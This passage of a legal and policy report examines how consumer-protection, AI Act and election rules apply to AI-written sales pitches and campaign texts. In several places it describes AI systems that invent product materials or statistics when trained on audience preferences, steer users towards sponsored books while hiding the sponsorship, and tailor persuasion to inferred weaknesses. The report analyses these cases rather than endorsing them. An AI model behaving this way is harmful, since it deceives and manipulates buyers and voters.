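A reviewer first lists what the pitch claims, including what it implies. The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so accurate small print may not make up for a false headline. If reasonable buyers could read a sentence in two ways and one reading is false, the seller is liable for that reading. A pitch is deceptive if it would mislead a significant minority of reasonable buyers, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that it deceived anyone.

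The next step is to look for the evidence behind each objective claim. Under the FTC's policy statement on substantiation, such a claim implies that the seller has grounds for it, so advertisers and their agencies need a reasonable basis before the advertisement runs. How much evidence they need depends on the type of claim, the consequences if it is false and the cost of checking it, among other things. For the material of a watch case, the manufacturer's specification should be enough. Running a claim without a reasonable basis is still a violation if evidence turns up later, although the FTC often considers it inappropriate to bring a case over a claim that has proved true.

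Sellers don't need evidence for praise that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. Lawyers call this puffery, and the FTC generally doesn't act against it. But when a company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC rejected the puffery defence because the phrase added credibility to an advertisement full of gross exaggerations about the device.

Materiality is often the easiest element to establish. The FTC presumes that express claims are material unless the seller shows otherwise. Showing otherwise may be harder for a company that trains models on customers' choices. If its own tests show that pitches mentioning silicone outsell otherwise identical ones, it can hardly argue that buyers don't care what the product is made of.

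### Applying the test to the watch case

The pitch doesn't mention what the case is made of. A seller only has to disclose what is needed to keep a pitch from misleading buyers. But urging the owner to "protect" a Garmin Fenix 5X implies that the case fits that watch and shields it from damage. If the seller knew that the case traps grit and scratches the screen, leaving that out would be deceptive.

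**"High-quality materials"** is probably puffery on its own. It is riskier next to a specific promise, such as a claim that the case survives drops, because buyers may then read it as a statement about durability. The FTC accepts consumer surveys as evidence of what an advertisement means to people, so a company could show the pitch to shoppers and ask what they believe about the case. If many of them say it won't crack, the company needs evidence to support that claim.

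Calling the case silicone is an express, objective claim about the product. If the case is really hard plastic, the claim is false and presumed material (likely to affect buyers' choices), so the pitch is very likely deceptive. El and Zou suggest that the pitch could break Section 5 simply because the product description given to the model doesn't mention silicone. That is only partly right, since the FTC would also look at the seller's evidence. A seller whose specification lists silicone could check the pitch against it and publish lawfully.

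Even a correct guess may be a violation if nobody checked it. The FTC requires a firm to "possess and rely upon" a reasonable basis, and a firm probably hasn't relied on a specification that nobody opened. The most useful compliance record is therefore a list that pairs each claim with the document supporting it and the date someone compared the two, which must be before publication.

The FTC is unlikely to pursue one wrong word about a cheap accessory. In its 1983 statement, it said it would take extra care before bringing a case over products that are inexpensive, easy to evaluate and frequently bought, because their sellers depend on repeat custom. It would be much more likely to act if a model invented product materials across a hundred thousand listings.

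### Europe and the United Kingdom

The main EU law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under the directive, a practice is misleading if it is likely to change the average consumer's decision about a transaction and either contains false information or is likely to deceive that consumer even though every fact is correct. The EU's Court of Justice has counted entering a shop as a decision about a transaction, so a false claim could count as misleading even if it only gets the consumer to click.

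The EU directive allows exaggeration that nobody is meant to take literally, so it would probably permit "high-quality materials", but it would prohibit a false claim about silicone. The EU is more lenient than the FTC when a seller makes a claim without evidence and the claim turns out to be true. EU authorities can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat it as inaccurate if the seller has none, but the directive doesn't require the seller to have gathered the evidence before the advertisement ran.

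On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would repeal the directive and put its substance into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The act would also add nearly twenty new obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026), the proposal would ban manipulative design, including false claims that a product is almost sold out, and the wider package would allow fines of up to 6% of global turnover in cross-border cases.

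*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) points out that the proposal also addresses personalised pricing and AI agents that act on people's behalf. How well it would protect consumers in these areas is uncertain, and *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves that question for later analysis. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, so a reviewer should still apply the 2005 directive.

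Britain replaced its version of the directive in April 2025 with part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The tests for misleading claims are similar, but the rules on omissions are stricter. A seller who invites people to buy must give them material information, such as the product's main characteristics, and the regulator no longer has to show that leaving it out would affect anyone's decision. The pitch that doesn't mention the product's material could therefore break the rules if it were the whole product page. The Competition and Markets Authority can now rule on breaches itself and fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover. Britain's advertising code also requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them, which is similar to the American rule on lucky guesses.

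### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act adds a ban aimed at the technology itself. Since February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU that meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Those techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
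3. People consequently take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of global turnover, whichever is higher.

"Purposefully" seems to require intent, but the second condition also covers techniques that only have a distorting effect. The Commission also recognises, in its February 2025 guidelines, that a system can learn manipulative techniques from human feedback without anyone planning it. Training on audience preferences is a clear example of how that could happen.

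The last condition excludes most ordinary selling. Someone misled about a watch case or an e-book loses only what it cost. A chatbot that pushes someone already in debt towards a loan they can't afford would more plausibly violate the ban. It is unclear whether small losses to millions of buyers add up to significant harm. The ban refers to harm to groups, but according to the Act's preamble, lawful ordinary advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

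The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how their providers can comply. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that providers of the most powerful models must always assess. The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The main concerns are long conversations, personal targeting and influence that people can't detect.

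This is a much larger danger than a misleading product page, and the code would not cover a typical sales model. The AI Act presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. A company that fine-tunes such a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power, which is far more than El and Zou used. So a provider's signature on the code is no evidence that a customer's fine-tuned sales model is safe.

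### Who answers for a claim that no person wrote

The seller who publishes the silicone claim is the first to be held responsible for it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a grieving customer after the airline's website chatbot gave him wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, because a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

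A seller can be found to have deceived customers in the United States or the EU even if it had good intentions. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice are closely relevant to AI-written claims. In 2013 the court held that a travel agency's brochure could be misleading because it promised exclusive hotel rooms that the hotels had also given to competitors, even though the agency had been careful and didn't know. In 2015 it held that wrong information given to one customer by mistake could also be an unfair practice. A seller therefore can't defend itself by arguing that its model hallucinated or that it misled only one person.

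Intent matters more when a regulator seeks money. For many violations of Section 5, the FTC must first win an administrative order and then sue in federal court (DLA Piper, 2026), where it has to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that deployed a model after an evaluator reported that it invented claims would be in a much worse position than one that had tested carefully and missed them.

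Liability beyond the seller is less certain. Advertising agencies share the duty to have evidence, which should matter to firms that write copy with AI for clients. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms strong legal protection for content that others provide, but it is unsettled whether this covers text that a platform's own model wrote. Meta's AdLlama is a hard case because the model writes the new version of an ad and the advertiser approves it. Newsroom America reports that in September 2026 the FTC began considering action against ad-optimisation practices that help impersonation scams. Such scams are a narrow category of fraud, but the FTC's move suggests some interest in the platform's role.

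For the company that supplies the model, the most relevant American case is the FTC's 2024 action against Rytr, a writing service. Rytr's tool generated detailed customer reviews with specifics that the user hadn't provided, much as the sales model added the detail about silicone. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. Deceptive reviews are still unlawful whether a person or a program writes them, as BABL AI's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* notes, so the reversal helps toolmakers more than the sellers who publish the reviews.

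### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Most of the FTC's recent AI cases concern false claims about AI rather than false claims written by AI. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three such marketing cases that the FTC filed between April 2025 and February 2026.

One defendant, Growth Cave, allegedly promised that its AI software would do nearly all the work of setting up an online course. Everything-PR reports that it settled in January 2026, with judgments of about $48.6 million, partly suspended because the defendants couldn't pay. Air AI, which sold conversational AI for sales calls, settled in March over the earnings it promised its business customers, not over anything its software told shoppers. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total for falsely claiming to offer an AI marketing service based on "active listening".

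A case brought by Italy's competition authority came closer to addressing the accuracy of a model's own output. In January 2026 the authority closed a consumer protection case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek after the company committed to clearer warnings about made-up answers. But that case, too, concerned what users knew about the product, and it didn't involve a chatbot inventing a feature to win a sale.

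AI-written pitches can still face enforcement despite the thin record, because regulators don't need a special AI case to act on a false product claim. They may never learn that a model wrote the claim. But because the record is thin, a company can't look up how a regulator treats claims that arise from training on audience preferences.

### Disclosing the advertiser and the machine

The FTC (2016) applies the same deception test to a message's format as to its claims, so an advertisement disguised as independent advice can be deceptive even if everything it says about the product is true. The EU directive bans search results that hide paid placement. The chatbots that concealed their sponsorship in the e-book experiment would probably violate both rules if a real shop used them. Labeling them as sponsored would address this objection, but it may do little to make them less persuasive.

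Telling people that they are talking to a machine is a separate duty. The AI Act has required this since August 2026 for systems that interact directly with people, unless it is obvious that they are dealing with a machine. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses to disclose a chatbot if it could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human.

California's bot law has been in force since 2019. As passed, it applies only when someone uses an automated account to communicate online with a person in California, intending to mislead that person about the account's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message. The aim must be to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. Clearly disclosing that the account is a bot removes liability.

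Under those conditions, a chatbot that poses as a human but describes the watch case accurately probably doesn't break the bot law. A chatbot that invents silicone may not break it either, because nobody at the company knew the claim was false. The law's requirement of knowing deception makes it poorly suited to faults that a model picks up in training. The law would also rarely apply to a product page written by a model, because the page isn't an account that interacts with anyone. The same limits apply when a campaign uses a bot, though separate rules on political advertising also apply.

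### Truthful but one-sided steering

In the e-book experiment, much of what the chatbots wrote to favour sponsored books was accurate. A regulator can object to the hidden sponsorship if such a chatbot appears neutral, but a violation is much harder to identify when a label reveals the sponsorship. Salespeople have always favoured their own stock, and no general rule requires them to be equally enthusiastic about every product.

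A proposal by the FTC (2026) could make undisclosed steering easier to challenge. Under the draft policy statement, published in July, it could be deceptive for an AI company to secretly direct its system's answers towards goals that users don't expect. The FTC is mainly concerned with ideology, particularly state laws that it believes push companies to alter accurate outputs. But the draft also covers "other objectives", according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), which could include selling a sponsor's product. Companies could avoid the problem with a prominent disclosure, but not one buried in the terms of service.

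The draft also treats errors caused by technical limits more leniently than deliberate steering. Audience-preference training doesn't fit clearly into either category, because the company chose to reward sales but didn't choose the resulting false claims. The leniency applies to what AI companies lead users to expect of their systems, so it wouldn't excuse a seller who publishes an invented claim in an advertisement without evidence.

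Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, supports telling consumers when a system pursues unexpected objectives but argues that other parts of the FTC's proposal depart from the agency's established approach to deception. The State Attorneys General (2026) agree that consumers value accuracy but object that the draft misunderstands how AI models work and how state and federal law fit together. Until the FTC adopts a final version, companies should treat the draft as a sign of the agency's thinking rather than a settled rule.

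Section 5 also bans unfair practices, which might include steering buyers without deceiving them. The FTC has used this ban to make sellers of home insulation publish a standard performance figure, because buyers had no other way to compare products. A similar rule could require shopping assistants to show the same facts about every option. But to prove unfairness, the FTC must show substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Steering someone to a slightly worse novel would be very unlikely to meet that test.

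### Persuasion fitted to one person

Both American and European law judge a sales message by how it would affect a typical member of its audience. If a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. It is unclear how this test applies when a chatbot adapts to each customer. If it gives a lonely shopper a warm, flattering pitch, that shopper is the whole audience, so there is no other member whose reaction could serve as the standard.

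Consumer law is harder to apply to an accurate pitch built around a weakness that the system has inferred in a shopper, such as anxiety about money, than to a false claim. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects groups that are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, if the seller could reasonably foresee the effect on them. It also bans undue influence, which it defines as using a position of power to apply pressure, but a friendly chatbot may not apply any pressure that a court would recognise. EU data protection law gives people the right to stop companies from profiling them for direct marketing, but they can use that right only if they know about the profiling.

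PolicyRisk's *Petition To Require AI Disclosure* (2026) describes a request for the US FTC to make companies reveal when they use AI for commercial profiling and price manipulation. The FTC took comments on the request until February 2026. With this disclosure, shoppers would know that a system is profiling them, but not which of their traits shaped the pitch.

Getting evidence is a more immediate problem than settling legal doctrine. A personal conversation may exist only in the seller's records, whereas anyone can save a copy of a public advertisement. Regulators and evaluators need the complete conversations, the information the system held about each customer and the version of the model that replied. They could then give the same model two customer profiles that differ in one trait, such as recent job loss, and compare its replies about the same product.

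## Checking campaign messages against election rules

Regulators can act against a seller who invents a fact about a watch case, but American candidates usually face only criticism for inventing facts about their own records. Campaigns used AI heavily in the 2026 midterm elections, so an evaluator needs to know which rules cover what a model writes for a campaign.

### What campaigns did in the 2026 midterms

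CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns using AI agents to text with voters. Campaign staff give a language model approved material and instructions on how to engage people. The agents record what voters care about, and some also try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic House candidate in West Virginia, used AI agents, though he called himself "personally pretty against AI".

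An early example comes from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, worked with the texting company Convos to message more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%. If the effects were similar to those in survey experiments, that many conversations might win a few hundred votes. Taylor won by a wide margin, so the result doesn't show whether the texts mattered.

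Another vendor, Vector Political, reported much higher response rates in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). It said that 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. It had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Those rates imply 125,000 to 250,000 replies and 12,500 to 50,000 long exchanges, so the figures are consistent only if a "conversation" means a long exchange. Comparing vendors therefore requires knowing what each one counts.

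Campaigns also spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Totals like this probably miss most AI-written text. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), an earlier count, found at least 164 AI-generated ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and visible signs of AI. Its researchers call the result an undercount. These methods would rarely detect a script that a model wrote and an actor read aloud.

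### Whether campaigns train on voters' responses

None of the texting vendors described here publicly claims to train a model on which messages persuaded voters. Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the system relies only on data from Defend Our Courts. Deseret News (2026) reports that the company trains its models only on a candidate's website, past remarks or talking points.

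"Trains" here probably means that Convos gives a general language model a website and a few speeches to work from. Those documents contain far too little text to teach a model to converse in any language, which Carroll told NPR the system can do. The model would keep everything it learned elsewhere, including its tendency to fill gaps with guesses.

Subtext, which runs a texting platform, comes closer to describing audience-preference training. Subtext and the AI company aKillion sell a service called IONCandidate, which answers texts in a candidate's voice and adds every exchange to the voter's file. In its announcement, Subtext promises that the more conversations there are, "the smarter the targeting and engagement becomes". That could mean retraining the model on replies or just improving the list of people to text.

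Campaigns select messages based on voters' responses. Grow Progress sells randomized tests of advertising scripts, mail and text messages, which it says measure what persuades people. In its *Persuasion Sandbox*, a client enters two to four versions, picks an audience and an outcome such as voting intention, and gets results within 24 hours. Campaigns tested advertisements in similar ways long before language models wrote them. If a model writes the versions, the test becomes best-of-k selection with real people in place of a reward model, and a version with an invented claim will win if it persuades people most, unless someone checks the claim.

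An evaluator should therefore ask whether voters' responses change the model's parameters, its instructions or only the choice of message.

### Voters who consult a chatbot themselves

Many people also ask general-purpose chatbots about their ballots. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter who spends hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot offers to compare candidates by his criteria but declines to tell him how to vote. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that chatbots get voting facts wrong and recommend candidates.

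A general-purpose chatbot's errors, such as wrong polling hours, can mislead as many people as a campaign's bot, or more. But no campaign wrote the chatbot's instructions or chose its model, and rules on political advertising mostly apply to a sponsor, which these conversations don't have. An evaluator should count them separately from conversations with campaign bots, because the AI company is responsible for fixing the chatbot's errors.

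### Why a false campaign claim is usually legal in the United States

The Constitution does not protect misleading product advertising. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the government may ban commercial messages more likely to deceive the public than to inform it. Political speech has the strongest constitutional protection, and much of it extends to falsehoods.

The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor, and the Supreme Court struck down the law that made this lie a crime. Four justices reasoned that a statement doesn't lose First Amendment protection just because it is false, and that the usual remedy for a false statement is to reply with the truth. Two others agreed with the result on narrower grounds and warned that in politics, prosecutors could choose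 whose lies to punish.

Lower courts then applied this reasoning to campaigns. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down Minnesota's ban on knowingly false claims about ballot questions. Two years later another appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false statements about candidates, partly because a preliminary finding could damage a campaign before anyone proved the statement false.

Some campaign falsehoods remain punishable:

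- **Defamation.** Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials can win damages if they prove that the speaker knew a damaging claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The same standard covers candidates.
- **False voting information.** The Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.
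- **Fraud for money.** In 2003 the Court allowed fraud cases against charity fundraisers who mislead donors about where their money goes. A bot that asks for donations, as IONCandidate does, therefore carries a legal risk that a bot asking only for votes does not.
- **Impersonation.** Federal law bars a candidate's campaign from fraudulently posing as its opponent in a damaging way. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) confirmed in 2024 that this applies whatever technology the campaign uses.

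Most of these rules depend on what someone knew or intended, which is hard to prove when training produced the false claim. Prosecutions can fail even when the deception was deliberate. In 2016, Douglass Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023, but an appeals court reversed the verdict in 2025 because prosecutors hadn't proved that he joined a conspiracy, as the statute required. If a texting bot gives out the wrong election date because of a model error, there may have been no conspiracy at all.

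### Deepfake laws and how courts have treated them

State legislatures have mostly responded to AI by regulating deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or voices). Deseret News counts 29 states that ban political deepfakes or require campaigns to disclose them, and notes that these laws don't affect how chatbots describe candidates. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos in 2026 carried no disclosure. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) attributes many of the missing disclosures to the patchwork of state laws.

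Courts have blocked several of these laws. California's law covered materially deceptive AI-generated audio and video about elections (Lyons, 2025, *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*). Parodists and humorists challenged it, and a federal judge in the Eastern District of California struck it down in August 2025 (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025).

Hawaii's law is the most relevant to written messages. Its definition of deceptive media began with "any information, including any video, image, or audio", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). An advertisement also had to depict someone in speech or conduct that never happened. A false written claim that an opponent took a bribe might have met that test. But a judge held the law unconstitutional in January 2026, and Calvert's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026) reports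 that the order against it is permanent.

A political committee in Montana altered photographs of candidates on its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained to the state's campaign regulator, and the committee sued. The judge found that the state law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was too broad for its purpose, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The order of 16 September protects only the committee and its treasurer, so the state can still enforce the law against others.

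Even where a deepfake law survives, it is poorly suited to checking messages from models trained on audience preferences. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee released an AI video of James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reading social media posts he had actually written. A typical deepfake law would apply to that video because the footage is fake, but not to a plain text message with an invented crime figure.

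### Rules on bots, calls and texts

NPR reports that North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell voters in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, and that New Jersey is considering a disclosure rule. California's requirement may be narrower if it rests on the state's bot law, which applies only to someone who intends to deceive. Elsewhere, campaigns can often decide for themselves whether to disclose. Convos encourages its clients to disclose the AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, and its co-founder Andrew Missey has found that some people talk for longer when they know.

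The main federal rule on automated calls depends on how a message sounds and how the campaign sends it. In January 2024, a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to skip the primary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then ruled that AI voices count as artificial voices under a 1991 law on robocalls. The ruling allows calls with AI voices if the recipient has agreed beforehand, although Wisconsin Public Radio describes them as illegal.

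The same law requires consent for texts from an automatic dialling system, but in 2021 the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence. A system that texts people from a voter list usually doesn't meet that definition, so a campaign's bot generally doesn't need voters' permission to text them, although it generally does to talk to them aloud.

### The European rules

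The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It covers messages spread by any means on behalf of a party or candidate, so it includes plain text. Each advertisement needs a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and links to further information, such as the amount spent. Advertisers can use personal data to target people online only if those people have explicitly consented to that use, and can't profile them by sensitive traits such as religion or political opinions. Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply.

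The regulation deliberately does not cover the content of advertisements, so a correctly labelled advertisement with an invented statistic complies. Sponsors must disclose AI used to target or deliver an advertisement, but not AI used to write it.

The AI Act fills part of this gap. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Most campaigns could meet that exception for a speech, but not for a chatbot that answers voters live. The Act also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which will bring duties on testing, accuracy and human oversight, though these don't apply yet. These duties could eventually matter most to an evaluator, because they would require a campaign chatbot's provider to show that it works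 accurately before anyone uses it. The Act's separate ban on manipulative AI requires significant harm, which a single misleading message is unlikely to cause.

| Rule | Written false claim, no fake image | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|
| US state deepfake laws | Usually not covered | Not covered if it is only text |
| US state bot disclosure | Not covered | The bot must identify itself, but can still make false claims |
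| US robocall law | Not covered | Spoken AI calls need consent |
| EU political advertising regulation | Label and sponsor required, accuracy not | Probably the same |
| EU AI Act | Disclosure, unless a person reviews the text | Disclosure now, accuracy duties later |

### An invented statistic a week before the vote

Suppose a former prosecutor is running for the US House in Tennessee. Her biography mentions the fraud trials she led. A model trained on voters' choices uses this to write a text message claiming that fraud in her district fell by 40%, a figure with no source. Her campaign sends the message to 200,000 people seven days before the election.

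No government body could realistically stop that message. The FEC regulates money, sponsorship and impersonation, and has no general power over accuracy. Tennessee makes it a misdemeanour to distribute campaign literature opposing a candidate while knowing it is false, but this message praises a candidate. Her opponent can't sue for defamation because the claim isn't about him. The FTC's rules apply only to commerce.

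Private actors could respond faster. Phone carriers require campaigns to register before sending bulk texts. They can also block messages that break their terms, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. The candidate's opponent and local reporters could publish a correction the same day if someone shows them the text. The campaign could also send its own correction, though it would have caught the figure before sending the text if it had checked each claim against the biography.

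Small changes to the case bring in other rules:

| What the model adds | Who could act | Before the vote? |
|---|---|---|
| A false figure about the candidate's own record | Carriers, rivals and the press | Yes, but nobody has to |
| A false claim that the opponent took bribes | The opponent, by suing for defamation | Almost certainly not, since courts rarely block speech in advance |
| The wrong election date | Election officials, by correcting it publicly; prosecutors, if someone intended it | A correction, yes; a conviction, no |
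| A false promise about how donations will be spent | Prosecutors and state attorneys general | Unlikely |

Federal law prohibits broadcasters from censoring a candidate's own advertisement, so a television station would have to air the 40% claim even if it knew the figure was false. It could refuse the same script from an outside group.

Punishment comes slowly even in flagrant cases. The fake Biden calls went out two days before New Hampshire voted. The FCC fined the consultant behind them $6 million eight months later, and a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. The FEC must give anyone accused of a violation at least 15 days to respond, so it couldn't resolve a contested complaint about a message sent in the final week before election day.

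France has a much faster procedure. In the three months before a national election, a judge can order measures to stop false claims spreading online, and must rule within 48 hours. The claim must be clearly false and likely to distort the vote, and it must be spread deliberately, on a large scale, and by artificial or automated means. France's Constitutional Council excluded mere exaggeration and partial inaccuracy, so the procedure might not cover the 40% figure.

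### Arguments over stricter rules

Private conversations weaken the main American argument against punishing lies. The reasoning in *Alvarez* relies on someone answering a false claim with a true one. A rival can answer a billboard or a television advertisement, but not 10,000 text conversations that nobody else has read. Dietram Scheufele, who studies communication at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Wisconsin Public Radio that AI makes it possible to spread misinformation at scale and almost in real time.

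Some people in the texting business share the concern. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told NPR that using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical, but that a disclaimer would make it a lot better. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive campaigns, thinks the risk that a bot will give false information or that voters will provoke it into offensive replies outweighs the benefits.

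South Australia has had a law on accuracy since 1985, which makes it an offence to publish an electoral advertisement containing a factual claim that is inaccurate and misleading to a material extent. The electoral commissioner can ask for a withdrawal and a retraction. The law would cover the 40% figure whoever wrote it, and doesn't require proof that the campaign knew the figure was false.

The case against such laws is that someone has to decide what is true during a campaign, and that person may have political loyalties. Candidates can also use complaints to attack their critics. In Montana, complaints from three candidates led a regulator to investigate a critic's flyers, and the critic had to wait until September for a court order. Seth Dillon is chief executive of The Babylon Bee, a satirical site that challenged the Hawaii and California laws. In a statement from Alliance Defending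 Freedom, the site's lawyers in Hawaii, he described such rules as treating "comedy like a crime". Applying these laws to an invented crime statistic is probably less dangerous than applying them to a parody video, but many campaign figures are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Whether crime fell 40%, for example, may depend on the years and offences the campaign picked.

Rules aimed only at AI are also hard to justify. They would punish a campaign when a model invents a figure but not when a staff member does, even though the figure misleads voters just as much either way.

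Disclosure rules are easier to defend in court. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements for political advertising by eight votes to one, in the same decision that removed limits on corporate election spending. But telling voters they are talking to an AI seems to make it only slightly less persuasive, and doesn't help them judge whether a claim is true.

A better rule would require campaigns to keep and publish what their bots write, with voters' own messages removed. It would let rivals, reporters and evaluators check the claims without giving any official the power to rule on them. American courts haven't tested such a rule for AI conversations, and a campaign would object that it exposes strategy. Vendors already store the exchanges, however, so keeping the record would cost little. Campaigns would have to publish the messages within a day or two for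 them to be useful before polling day.
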